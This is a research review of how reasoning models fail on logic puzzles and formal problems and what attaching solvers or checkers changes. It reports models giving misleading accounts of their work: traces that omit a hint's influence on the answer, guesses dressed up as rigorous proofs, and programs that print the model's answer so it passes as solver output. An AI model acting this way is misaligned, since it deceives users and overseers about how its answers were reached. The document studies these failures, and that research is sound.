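Harder written puzzles give models far more chances to make mistakes, and there is less evidence on how consistently models solve them. Liang and colleagues ran each HardcoreLogic puzzle four times, but their main results are averages across the runs, which don't show whether a model solved the same puzzles each time.

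## What reasoning traces reveal about how answers go wrong

A wrong final answer gives little clue to its cause, so researchers read the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it answers. But a trace isn't a recording of the computation inside the model, so an error in the trace may not be what made the answer wrong.

### Four ways to study a trace

In the three-house puzzle from the first section, clue 4 puts Chloe to the left of Ben, so Ben can't live in house 1. Suppose a model's trace puts him there anyway. If the steps are in a fixed format, a program can check them in order against the clues and stop at the first illegal one, as Apple's simulator did with lists of moves. Most traces are rambling prose, so researchers more often have people or another model read them and label the errors, as Liang and colleagues did with HardcoreLogic. The model may have corrected a labeled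 error later in the trace.

Researchers can test whether an error matters by inserting it themselves. They add the false statement that Ben lives in house 1 to a correct partial trace, let the model continue, and compare its accuracy with runs that continued from the unaltered trace. They can also change the question, for example by adding that an expert thinks Ana lives in house 1. If the model switches to that answer but its trace never mentions the expert, the trace has left out what changed the answer, and researchers call it unfaithful.

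### Friendships that nobody listed

In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) gave models 500 graph-colouring problems, 306 of them solvable, in two wordings. In one, eight people are going to a party in red, green, blue or yellow shirts, and no two friends may wear the same colour. The prompt lists every friendship. In the other, the people are numbered points and the friendships are lines, called edges. Each model tried each problem five times in each wording.

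The reasoning models, all from late 2024 or the first half of 2025, varied widely in accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 20% of the solvable party problems wrong, while o3-mini at high effort made two mistakes in 2,500 attempts at the party version and none on the numbered one. Both o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made far fewer errors at high effort than at low effort. Standard models had done much worse in the pair's previous study, *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025), where every model made errors even with four points and two colours.

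Nearly all the reasoning models erred most often by calling a solvable problem impossible. Their traces suggested that this happened because they were using friendships that weren't in the prompt.

One invented friendship can make a solvable problem seem impossible. Suppose four people have three shirt colours between them, friends must wear different colours, and every pair are friends except George and Heather. George and Heather can both wear red, and the other two can wear green and blue. If a model invents a friendship between George and Heather, all four people need different colours, so the model reasons correctly from a false fact when it concludes that the problem is impossible.

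Heyman and Zylberberg searched the traces with a program, checked its findings by hand, and tested whether each wrong "impossible" would have been right if the invented edges had existed. The answer would have been right in 33 of 39 cases for DeepSeek-R1 on the numbered version and 15 of 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the party version, but only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini at low effort on the numbered version. These counts are minimums because the search could miss invented edges. Many other traces contained invented edges but didn't end in a wrong "impossible", sometimes because the model corrected its mistake.

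The invented edge usually joined the last two points in the list (6 and 7, or George and Heather), so Heyman and Zylberberg could test its effect without reading traces. They generated solvable graphs that had no edge between 6 and 7 but would become unsolvable with one. Almost every model made more errors on these than on other solvable graphs with similar numbers of edges. Each comparison graph also had at least one missing edge that would have made it unsolvable, so the main difference was whether that edge was the one models tend to invent. This is strong evidence that the invented edges caused wrong answers.

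The pair also revised their earlier explanation, which blamed poor searching because errors rose on graphs that were harder to colour without backtracking. When they held the number of edges fixed, o1-mini and R1 made fewer errors on those graphs, so searching was probably not the main problem.

Standard language models also invent edges. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 was asked to check finished colourings, it typically picked two points of the same colour and wrongly claimed that an edge joined them.

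### Losing track of the board

A model can also start from the right facts and lose track of them while reasoning. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with six kinds of grid puzzle. GPT-5 mini at high effort did best, solving 71% of the easy puzzles and 24% of the hard ones. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 58% and 10%. Llama 4 Maverick, a standard model, solved at most 1% of even the easy ones.

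The team had GPT-5 mini label errors in 750 of DeepSeek's traces, 455 of which had ended in a wrong answer. They then inserted four types of error into the opening part of correct solutions and let DeepSeek continue. They tested each type on 300 examples each of two puzzles, Bridges and Undead. In Bridges, the player joins numbered islands so that each has the stated number of bridges. In Undead, the player places monsters among mirrors so that the right number is visible from each edge of the grid.

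| Error | What happens | Share of wrong traces, all puzzles | Drop when inserted: Bridges | Drop when inserted: Undead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost state | The board no longer matches the model's own moves | 18% | 8 points (borderline) | 12 points |
| Forgotten constraint | A move breaks a rule, such as one bridge too many | 4% | 11 points | 11 points |
| Early commitment | The model pursues a wrong start for at least three steps | 32% | 21 points | 11 points |
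| Repetition | The model repeats the same moves from the same position | 33% | None measurable | None measurable |

Forgotten constraints were rare in the traces but harmful, whereas repetition did no harm, even though it looks bad. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that forgetting a constraint is harmful because the board and the list of moves still agree after a rule is broken, so the model can find the error only by checking the rules. When they altered the board to simulate a lost state, the list of moves was still correct, and the model could compare the two. Even so, forgotten constraints appeared in too few wrong traces to account for most of DeepSeek's failures. Lost state was a bigger problem in Bridges, appearing in 47% of the 45 wrong traces.

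Some errors began with misreading the grid. When the team wrote the same puzzles as rows of comma-separated numbers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on Bridges rose from 58% to 95%. But DeepSeek's accuracy on Undead fell from 44% to 18% with the same change.

Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in Bridges is extracting the constraints from the grid, and that models can reason well enough once they have them. Their last experiment supports this only in part. They gave DeepSeek an outside program that tracked the board and reported the remaining bridge counts and legal moves. Invalid boards fell from half of the answers to none, but the number of hard puzzles solved rose only from 20 to 25 out of 50. The remaining failures occurred despite reliable information about the board, so DeepSeek must also have had trouble choosing moves.

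### Accepting wrong reasoning

Errors like these do less damage if the model detects them. *RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do, using 1,737 puzzles from mock exams for Indian government jobs. Most involve putting people in order or seating them around a table. The researchers asked one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, whether the reasoning of another, DeepSeek-R1, was sound on puzzles that R1 had got wrong. They asked again about the reasoning that QwQ had accepted, and in a separate test had QwQ judge its own wrong reasoning.

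| Wrong reasoning that QwQ judged | Called flawed | Accepted | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's | 44% | 45% | 11% |
| R1's again, after QwQ had accepted it | 4% | 44% | 51% |
| Its own | 17% | 68% | 15% |

In one case, R1 misread a clue about relative position and concluded that Anu sat third to the left. QwQ approved the reasoning as a logical step-by-step deduction without working out the seating itself. Halder and colleagues call this a "hallucination cascade", in which one model's error passes to the next.

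They attribute QwQ's greater leniency towards its own work to a bias in its own favour, but the difference in puzzles could also explain it. QwQ had failed every puzzle in the test of its own reasoning, but it could probably solve some of those that R1 had failed, and it is easier to find mistakes in reasoning about a puzzle one can solve. All the reasoning in these tests was flawed, so the results don't show how often QwQ would reject sound reasoning. QwQ also had only 8,192 tokens, which is not many for a model that writes long traces.

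*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with more encouraging results. The researchers interrupted the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They inserted wrong steps, made-up facts, random characters or unrelated text, then sampled eight continuations. In most settings, the models still answered nearly all problems correctly in at least five of the eight. Larger models recovered better, and early interruptions did more harm than late ones.

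Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" seem to be part of the recovery. They became more common after some of the harmful insertions. Accuracy fell when von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace, which kept its content but removed many of these expressions of doubt. Recovering from some insertions also made the trace more than three times as long.

The experiment used only problems that all nine models had solved, so a model that detected something odd could usually work out the answer again. QwQ judged puzzles that it or R1 had failed, and TopoBench's puzzles were often too hard for DeepSeek. Reasoning models seem to correct errors most reliably on problems they can solve easily, where they also make the fewest errors.

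Von Recum and colleagues also tested whether models can find the first wrong step in a finished piece of reasoning. On logical deduction problems, o3 found it 83% of the time and GPT-4, a standard model, 41%. In a closer comparison between two versions of Qwen3-30B, the thinking version found 77% of the errors and the standard version 57%. On problems about tracking shuffled objects, though, the two were almost equal, at 84% and 83%. Two models trained on R1's outputs did worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction, so learning to write long traces doesn't always make a model good at finding errors.

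### False solutions to impossible formulas

Some wrong answers come from using an unsuitable method throughout. A single working assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but proving that one is unsatisfiable usually requires splitting the problem into cases and finding a contradiction in each. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (August 2026), Sourav and Balwani found that some models keep testing assignments when they should be looking for contradictions.

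One study tested two Qwen3 models, two Llama 3 models and OLMo2-13B on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and used a program to label each sentence of their reasoning traces by its function, such as trying values, checking clauses or looking for a contradiction. Llama3-70B was right on 53% of the satisfiable formulas but only 16% of the unsatisfiable ones. It claimed a solution for 80% of the unsatisfiable formulas. In the traces behind these false claims, the model checked proposed assignments more and searched for contradictions less than in traces that reached the right verdict.

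Sourav and Balwani then reran Llama on the problems it had failed, prompting it to split each problem into cases, follow the consequences and look for contradictions. Accuracy rose from 13% to 85%, and Llama corrected 44 of 52 false claims. When simply asked to try again, it corrected only six.

The improvement may be partly an effect of suggestion. The successful prompt also included a hint that the formula might be unsatisfiable, and every formula in the test was. Llama could have improved just by answering "unsatisfiable" more often, and nobody checked the proofs. The results of the plain retry also suggest that Llama's answers were easy to change. The percentages imply that it classified eight of 60 formulas correctly at first, and it seems to have got all eight wrong after a prompt that its previous answer might be wrong. Running the same prompts on satisfiable formulas would show how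 much of the gain came from better proofs.

This failure has been found mostly in standard models. Qwen3, a family of hybrid models, solved nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas, although it differs from Llama and OLMo in many ways besides reasoning training. But reasoning models can make the same mistake. In Es-sebbani and colleagues' 2-SAT tests, they falsely claimed that some formulas were satisfiable.

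### What a trace leaves out

All these studies depend on a connection between the trace and the answer. Researchers doubted that connection before reasoning models existed. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations.

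Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an expert's opinion and what looked like a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The other traces contained an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint's influence.

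Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, always hinting at a wrong answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1's rate was 75%, almost twice the earlier figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The rate also depends on how the traces are judged. One method gave an average of 70% across all models, and another gave 83%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the same two methods gave 68% and 99%.

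Such rates are also rough because Young counted a hint as influential if the model's answer changed to the hinted one, but some answers change between runs anyway. Telling a model that it had previously chosen the wrong option changed the answer in only about 11% of runs, so chance changes could make up a fair share of those cases. If the change was due to chance, a model that doesn't mention the hint has left nothing out. This may help explain why models acknowledged this hint least often, 36% of the time. The hint that claimed to come from a stolen answer key changed 54% of answers, and models acknowledged it 79% of the time.

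Most of these questions tested knowledge and science. For logic, Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who tested hints on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged 95% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A correct solution to a logic puzzle may therefore depend partly on a hint that the trace doesn't mention.

Traces can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that models sometimes gave conflicting arguments for logically equivalent questions, such as which of two places lies further south. This was rare, at 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.49% for ChatGPT-4o, 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. On hard mathematics problems, models also sometimes used subtly illogical steps to make a guess look like a rigorous proof.

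A trace can be wrong even when the answer is right. This happened in small models trained to find paths through mazes, and in more than half of the correct "if … then" verdicts that Tong and colleagues checked in Lean. Judging an answer by its trace can therefore lead a reader to reject a right answer or accept a wrong one.

### Whether the traces are reasoning

Kambhampati's group, which trained the small maze models, argues from such results that the text of a trace has no dependable meaning for the reader, though it accepts that writing one improves answers (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*). Training usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing pushes the steps to be valid. In the group's maze experiments, reinforcement learning raised accuracy without necessarily making the traces more valid,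 and *Beyond Semantics* reports cases in which validity fell as accuracy rose.

They also worry about the effect on readers. In one of the group's studies, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one when they saw the model's trace or a summary of it. In another, a smaller model became more accurate when trained on R1's traces than on tidier ones, but people found R1's the hardest to follow, so the traces that help a model learn may be quite different from those that help a reader. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, similarly argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, meaning a dependable account of how the model reached its answer.

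In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported that researchers were still divided. Kambhampati suggested that the extra text makes the right answer easier to retrieve, much as mumbling to oneself can jog the memory. William Merrill, who helped prove the theorems about written steps, had also worked on a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain. Another study found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some open models' traces had little effect on the answer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed, saying that the company's model reasons as a human would. He dismissed Apple's results as a training quirk of obsolete models that was gone from GPT-5.5 onwards, but the article gives no measurements to support this.

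The experiments with inserted errors are the best evidence that a trace's content matters. A broken rule in a Bridges solution lowered DeepSeek's score by 11 points, while repeated text didn't lower it at all. If traces worked only by filling space or helping a model recall information, the broken rule should have done no more harm than the repetition. Heyman and Zylberberg also noticed in the traces which edge the models tended to invent, and used this to predict which graphs the models would get wrong. That probably wouldn't have worked if the traces had no connection to how the models reached their answers.

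This doesn't refute everything that Kambhampati's group says. A few steps in a trace can decide the answer while many others do nothing, and a trace can affect the answer without being a complete or accurate account of what produced it. Familiar signs of careful thought aren't dependable either, because a model that keeps revising its reasoning may be correcting an error or may be making no progress. Von Recum and colleagues found that expressions of doubt help reasoning models recover. But when Sourav and Balwani compared a standard model's right and wrong attempts at the same formula, the wrong ones contained more backtracking.

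The two sides also rely on different models. Kambhampati's group can check the maze traces step by step because they trained small models to write them in a fixed format. Nobody can do that with thousands of words of ordinary prose from a large model, so the maze results don't show how often a large model's trace is invalid.

### When only a summary is public

Researchers usually can't see the reasoning traces of the strongest models. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw chains of thought from their reasoning models. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry. The company released a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts produced with the help of another model, although Bubeck said it had released the chain of thought itself.

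Some models' reasoning traces are hidden, which limits what the studies can cover. Maniparambil and colleagues analysed DeepSeek V3.2 because it was the best model in their test with a visible trace, although GPT-5 mini had solved more of the hard puzzles. Heyman and Zylberberg had to rely on the explanations that o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave with their answers, and o1-mini's explanations weren't detailed enough to search for invented edges. A model writes such an explanation after it has finished reasoning, so it may leave out false starts or correct earlier mistakes.

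Young's experiment suggests how much readers can miss when they see only the final answer. Using a rough keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 88% of the traces but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A follow-up analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reports that the acknowledgement appeared only in the trace in 55% of cases. A company's summary of a trace might preserve more than the final answer does, but outsiders can't compare it with the original.

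Most of the detailed evidence on how reasoning goes wrong comes from open models and older closed models. If a leading model of late 2026 colours a graph correctly, researchers outside the company can't tell whether it has stopped inventing edges or still invents them and corrects the mistake before answering.

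## What changes when a solver or checker is attached

Outsiders can't read the traces of the strongest models, but a program can often check their answers, so how the model reached them matters less. Developers combine models with solvers or checkers in two main ways. The model can translate the problem for a solver, which does the searching, or it can propose answers while a checker rejects the wrong ones. Where neither program is available, developers can split the problem into tiny steps, call the model several times on each step, and choose the result by vote.

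### One timetable, three arrangements

Suppose a school must schedule one-hour art, biology and chemistry lessons in one room at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00. Biology must come straight after art, and chemistry must end by 11:00. The only order that works is chemistry, art, biology.

If the model translates, it writes the rules in a formal language. With a, b and c as the starting hours, they become

a, b and c all different; b = a + 1; c + 1 ≤ 11.

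The solver returns c = 9, a = 10 and b = 11. A complete solver gives the strongest guarantee of the three arrangements, because its answer satisfies every rule it received, and if no answer exists, it can prove that too. But the guarantee covers only the rules as the model wrote them. If the model writes c ≤ 11, confusing the end of the lesson with its start, the solver may return the order art, biology, chemistry. Chemistry then ends at noon, and no error message appears.

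If the model proposes timetables and a checker tests them, the first attempt might be art, biology, chemistry. The checker reports that chemistry ends too late, the model tries again, and the loop stops when an answer passes. As long as the checker is sound and has the right rules, every answer that passes is valid, however poor the model is. But the loop may never find a valid answer, and repeated failure doesn't show whether one exists. If art also had to start at 9:00, no timetable would work, and the model could keep proposing them forever.

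Kambhampati's group described this arrangement in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). The model generates candidate plans and can help people complete a vague specification, while external critics accept or reject the plans. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) explains that the critics have to be external because models that check their own solutions accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones. Reasoning models have become much better at planning since then, so they should need fewer attempts, but the guarantee of correctness still comes from the critics.

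Voting needs a fixed procedure. The school could list all six orders and have the model test one order against one rule at a time, which makes 12 small questions. Separate calls to the model answer each question until one answer is three votes ahead. The result is very likely to be right, but not guaranteed. If each call is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, about one vote in a million gives the wrong answer. But if most calls misread "over by 11:00" in the same way, voting makes the mistake almost certain.

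### Swapping neighbours with and without a solver

How much a solver helps depends partly on how much of the work it takes over. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested a case where it takes over nearly all of it. Each model had to put a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. A program applied the swaps and checked the result. On lists that needed more than 20 swaps, the twelve models succeeded 17% to 42% of the time alone, and 76% to 94% of the time when they could call an exact search program.

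| Model | Kind | Alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 18% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Standard | 28% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 28% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 40% | 93% |

R1 led GPT-4o by 11 points without the solver and by about 3 points when both had it, so the solver made up for most of R1's advantage.

The test favours solvers because the models had nothing to translate. The prompt supplied both lists and the exact form of the call, and the remaining failures came from formatting, parsing and copying. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper bound on a solver's benefit.

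They also claim a limit on what models can do alone. Their "deterministic horizon" is the number of steps at which accuracy falls to 50%, and it lay between 19 and 31 for the models they tested. In their account, the chance of a mistake grows with every step. For GPT-4o, the fitted formula is

error rate at step d = 0.02 + 0.001 × d,

which puts the horizon at about 22 steps. For 95% accuracy, the same formula allows only about 2.4 steps.

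Guo and colleagues attribute the limit to attention, which spreads more thinly as the text grows. As evidence, they report that training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 solutions of ideal length raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points. Results from one small model can't establish a limit for all transformers, and results on other tasks don't fit a general limit of 19 to 31 steps. Corrêa and colleagues found that models without tools wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5. If a model had a 50% chance of completing 31 steps and a constant error rate per step, it would complete 200 steps about 1% of the time and 1,729 steps less than once in 10^16 attempts.

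GPT-5 wasn't among the twelve models, and its longest plan was for a lift that can take passengers one at a time, which requires little bookkeeping. R1 is a closer comparison because its horizon on the swapping task was 29 steps. In Apple's experiment, R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 255 moves, in 18% of attempts. If R1 had a constant error rate that matched a 29-step horizon, it would be expected to succeed in about 0.2% of attempts.

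The horizon is therefore better understood as a measurement of certain models on certain tasks. Running o3 and o3-mini at medium effort may also have lowered it. The 8,192-token cap on visible output probably mattered less, since the cap and timeouts together cut off only 12 of 2,880 sampled traces.

### A planner that helped one model and not another

In the swapping task, the problem was already in a form the solver could use. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had to translate ordinary English into PDDL, the formal language for planning tasks. A conventional planner then looked for a plan, a validator reported faults, and the model could revise its translation up to four times. The table shows success rates over three runs of 50 problems each.

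| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Obfuscated logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
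| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

GPT-5.4 could describe the first four kinds of problem well enough for a planner to use, although it failed to solve most of them alone. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no room to improve. GPT-5.4's low scores may be partly due to how little it reasoned, since it also scored only 3.7% in SCHEDBench, where it ran on default settings.

The planner didn't help either model with the last three tasks, which are constraint problems about dates and availability. A planner with the right rules should not fail 97% of the time on trip planning, so the fault probably lies in GPT-5.4's translations or in the grading. GPT-5-mini graded each plan by comparing it with a reference answer, a method that La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge is brittle. The weaker GPT-5-mini did gain from the planner on all three tasks, most of all on meetings, where its score rose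 from 24% to 53%.

### When translating does worse than solving

A broader comparison was less favourable to solvers. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on four kinds of problem (calendars, meetings, trips and logic grids), with 100 of each. The models either answered directly or wrote a program to find the answer, using the Z3 solver or their own search in Python. They could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no solution.

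Programs did worse than direct answers in 15 of the 24 pairs of model and dataset, according to the paper's abstract. The breakdown in its text gives a total of 16, with 12 of 16 pairs for reasoning models and 4 of 8 for standard models. Reasoning models are better at solving such problems directly, so a faulty translation can lower their accuracy more.

The researchers checked 80 examples from Qwen3 and GPT-5 by hand and found that most errors of meaning, like the one in the school timetable, were rules that the model had written down wrongly, such as treating a start time as an end time. These made up 95% of Qwen3's errors of meaning. Revision rarely helps with them because the program runs normally and returns an answer.

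Translation also got worse as problems grew, even though it requires no search. In 10 of 12 comparisons, translation was less than half as accurate on the 20% of problems with the most constraints as on the 20% with the fewest. As with long lists of moves, small error rates could explain much of this. A model that translates each rule correctly 98% of the time would get every rule right 82% of the time on a problem with 10 rules, but only 45% of the time on one with 40.

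Sometimes the model solves the problem itself instead of leaving it to the program. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models told to let the program do the solving. In 85% of the reasoning traces, the model tried out values anyway, usually until it had a complete answer. Most programs then searched from scratch, so the model's own effort was redundant. But 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of the answer from the trace, and some just printed it.

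A program that prints the model's answer looks like a solver's work but doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. When the answer in the trace was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong, whereas 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently were right. A simple remedy for calendar and meeting problems was to hide the values until the program ran. In the school timetable, the model would read that chemistry must be over by T1, a placeholder for the hidden time, and write c + 1 ≤ T1. Hiding the values removed 97% of the solving from the traces without lowering accuracy.

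### Shortcuts and changed wording

A model can also spoil a good translation by trying to speed up the search. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write programs to solve 100 kinds of problem, and ran the programs on 4,577 cases. One prompt asked only for a correct program, while the other also asked for an efficient search. The table gives the results for programs that call OR-Tools, a conventional solver, from Python.

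| Model | Cases solved: plain prompt | Cases solved: efficiency prompt | Returned answers that passed: plain prompt | Returned answers that passed: efficiency prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.9% | 36.5% | 83.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 70.2% | 71.1% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6% | 72.2% | 87.8% | 88.7% |

Asking for efficiency clearly lowered only DeepSeek's overall score, but no model gained much from it. Typical speed-ups were 3% to 12%, and accuracy fell sharply on some kinds of problem. Wang and colleagues traced the losses to unverified shortcuts, such as bounds that excluded valid answers. In the timetable, a model might reason that biology has to follow art and add a rule that art comes first. That would exclude the only valid order, and the solver would then correctly prove that the altered problem has no solution.

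Even with the plain prompt, more than a tenth of the answers from these programs failed an independent check. Some of those answers may have been valid but not optimal, because 42 of the 100 problem types asked for the best solution. For every model, programs that searched without a solver solved fewer cases. MiniZinc, a language designed for stating constraints, also gave lower scores than Python, although both used the same solver. Wang and colleagues think this is because the models are more familiar with Python.

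Familiarity may also explain why wording matters. In *When Words Change the Model*, Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) rewrote ten standard constraint problems and Sudoku with new stories, aiming to keep the logic the same. GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 then translated both versions into MiniZinc. Claude 4 captured all 11 original problems, but no model captured more than 8 of the rewritten ones. When the rewritten descriptions also included a misleading sentence, DeepSeek-R1 did best, capturing 5.

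One rewritten problem replaced cars with knapsacks. All three models wrote a single total for the knapsacks instead of a number for each type, a mistake none had made with cars. Pellegrino and Mauro suspect that the models knew the car problem from training. But some of the misleading sentences arguably changed the task. One, in a disguised Sudoku, called for as many kinds of queen as possible, which a person could also read as a request to find a maximum.

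Solvers can also be too strict when people leave assumptions unstated. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that models often accepted a conclusion that the solver could not prove, because the translation left out a connecting assumption that the models had relied on. Results also depend on the choice of solver. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), solvers of Z3's type did well on constraint puzzles but scored 36% on a test of rules with exceptions, where guessing gives 33%. A language suited to such rules scored 93%.

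### A million moves by vote

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) relied on voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, called the model separately for each vote on a move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. Voting on a move continued until one reply led every other by three votes.

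Suppose each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative. If a reply must get k votes ahead, the chance of completing s moves without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s).

The error rate for short replies was around 1 in 1,000. With that rate and 1,048,575 moves, the formula gives:

| Lead required | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | practically 0 |
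| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The formula assumes independent mistakes, but errors recurred on some moves, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. To limit this, MAKER discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. A long reply on such a small task was usually a sign of confusion, and replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a standard model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, had failed on puzzles with about eight or more disks when it worked in batches without a vote. On single moves, small standard models had error rates comparable to reasoning models, so extended reasoning added little once the task was split into single moves.

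The result depended heavily on the strategy in the prompt, however. That strategy determined the right move at every position, so no call had to plan ahead. In Sokoban, the best first push may depend on dozens of later ones, and most calls could vote for the same plausible but wrong move. Meyerson and colleagues say the method requires that the right answer to each step be likely and that no wrong answer be more likely.

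### Proofs that a computer has checked

As with 2-SAT and Sokoban, a checker can confirm that a timetable is impossible if the model supplies a proof. If art is fixed at 9:00, the proof is that biology must be at 10:00, so chemistry must start at 11:00 and would end too late. Lean can check any kind of mathematical proof, and in 2026 models used it on problems much harder than any puzzle.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it under four criteria.

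The first criterion addresses mistranslation, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be worthless. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The community also confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of these checkers found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and intermediate results). The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions.

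The proof is strong evidence that a reasoning model working with an expert and an exact checker can produce correct logic on a far larger scale than any puzzle test. It doesn't show how often the model's unchecked answers are right. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and the finished proof contains no record of failed attempts. Torres also mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Those are only the successes, so calculating a success rate would require knowing how many problems the model tried.

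Even a very low success rate per attempt could have been enough. If only one attempt in 1,000 were right, 5,000 independent attempts would include a correct proof 99% of the time, and Lean would identify it. An unchecked first attempt would almost always be wrong.

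## What deliberation costs and when it is wasted

Long reasoning makes each attempt at a problem more expensive, which can make thousands of attempts impractical. A reasoning model may write 15 times as many tokens as a standard model on the same formula, and the user pays for all of them even if they don't change the answer.

### The price of one answer

AI companies charge one rate for input tokens (the prompt) and a higher rate for output tokens. The reasoning trace counts as output even though users don't see it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers pay for the full trace, not for the shorter summary they may receive. In a sample response in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens were thinking. With rates in dollars per million tokens, the price of an answer is

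price = (input tokens × input rate + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output rate) / 1,000,000.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same as Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The token counts come from Verma's tests of several models on odd-and-even formulas. On the expander formulas, the standard model Llama 3.3 wrote a median of 555 tokens and the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote 8,385. The table shows what answers of those lengths would cost at OpenAI's rates, assuming a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

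| Answer | Output tokens | At Sol's rates | At Astra's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, median | 555 | 0.8 cents | 3 cents |
| Reasoning model, median | 8,385 | 8.6 cents | 34 cents |
| Reasoning model, at its token limit | 16,384 | 17 cents | 66 cents |

The reasoning model's answer costs about 11 times as much as the standard model's. Because these are two different models, the gap isn't purely the effect of reasoning. The median also leaves out runs that reached the limit, so it understates the reasoning model's cost.

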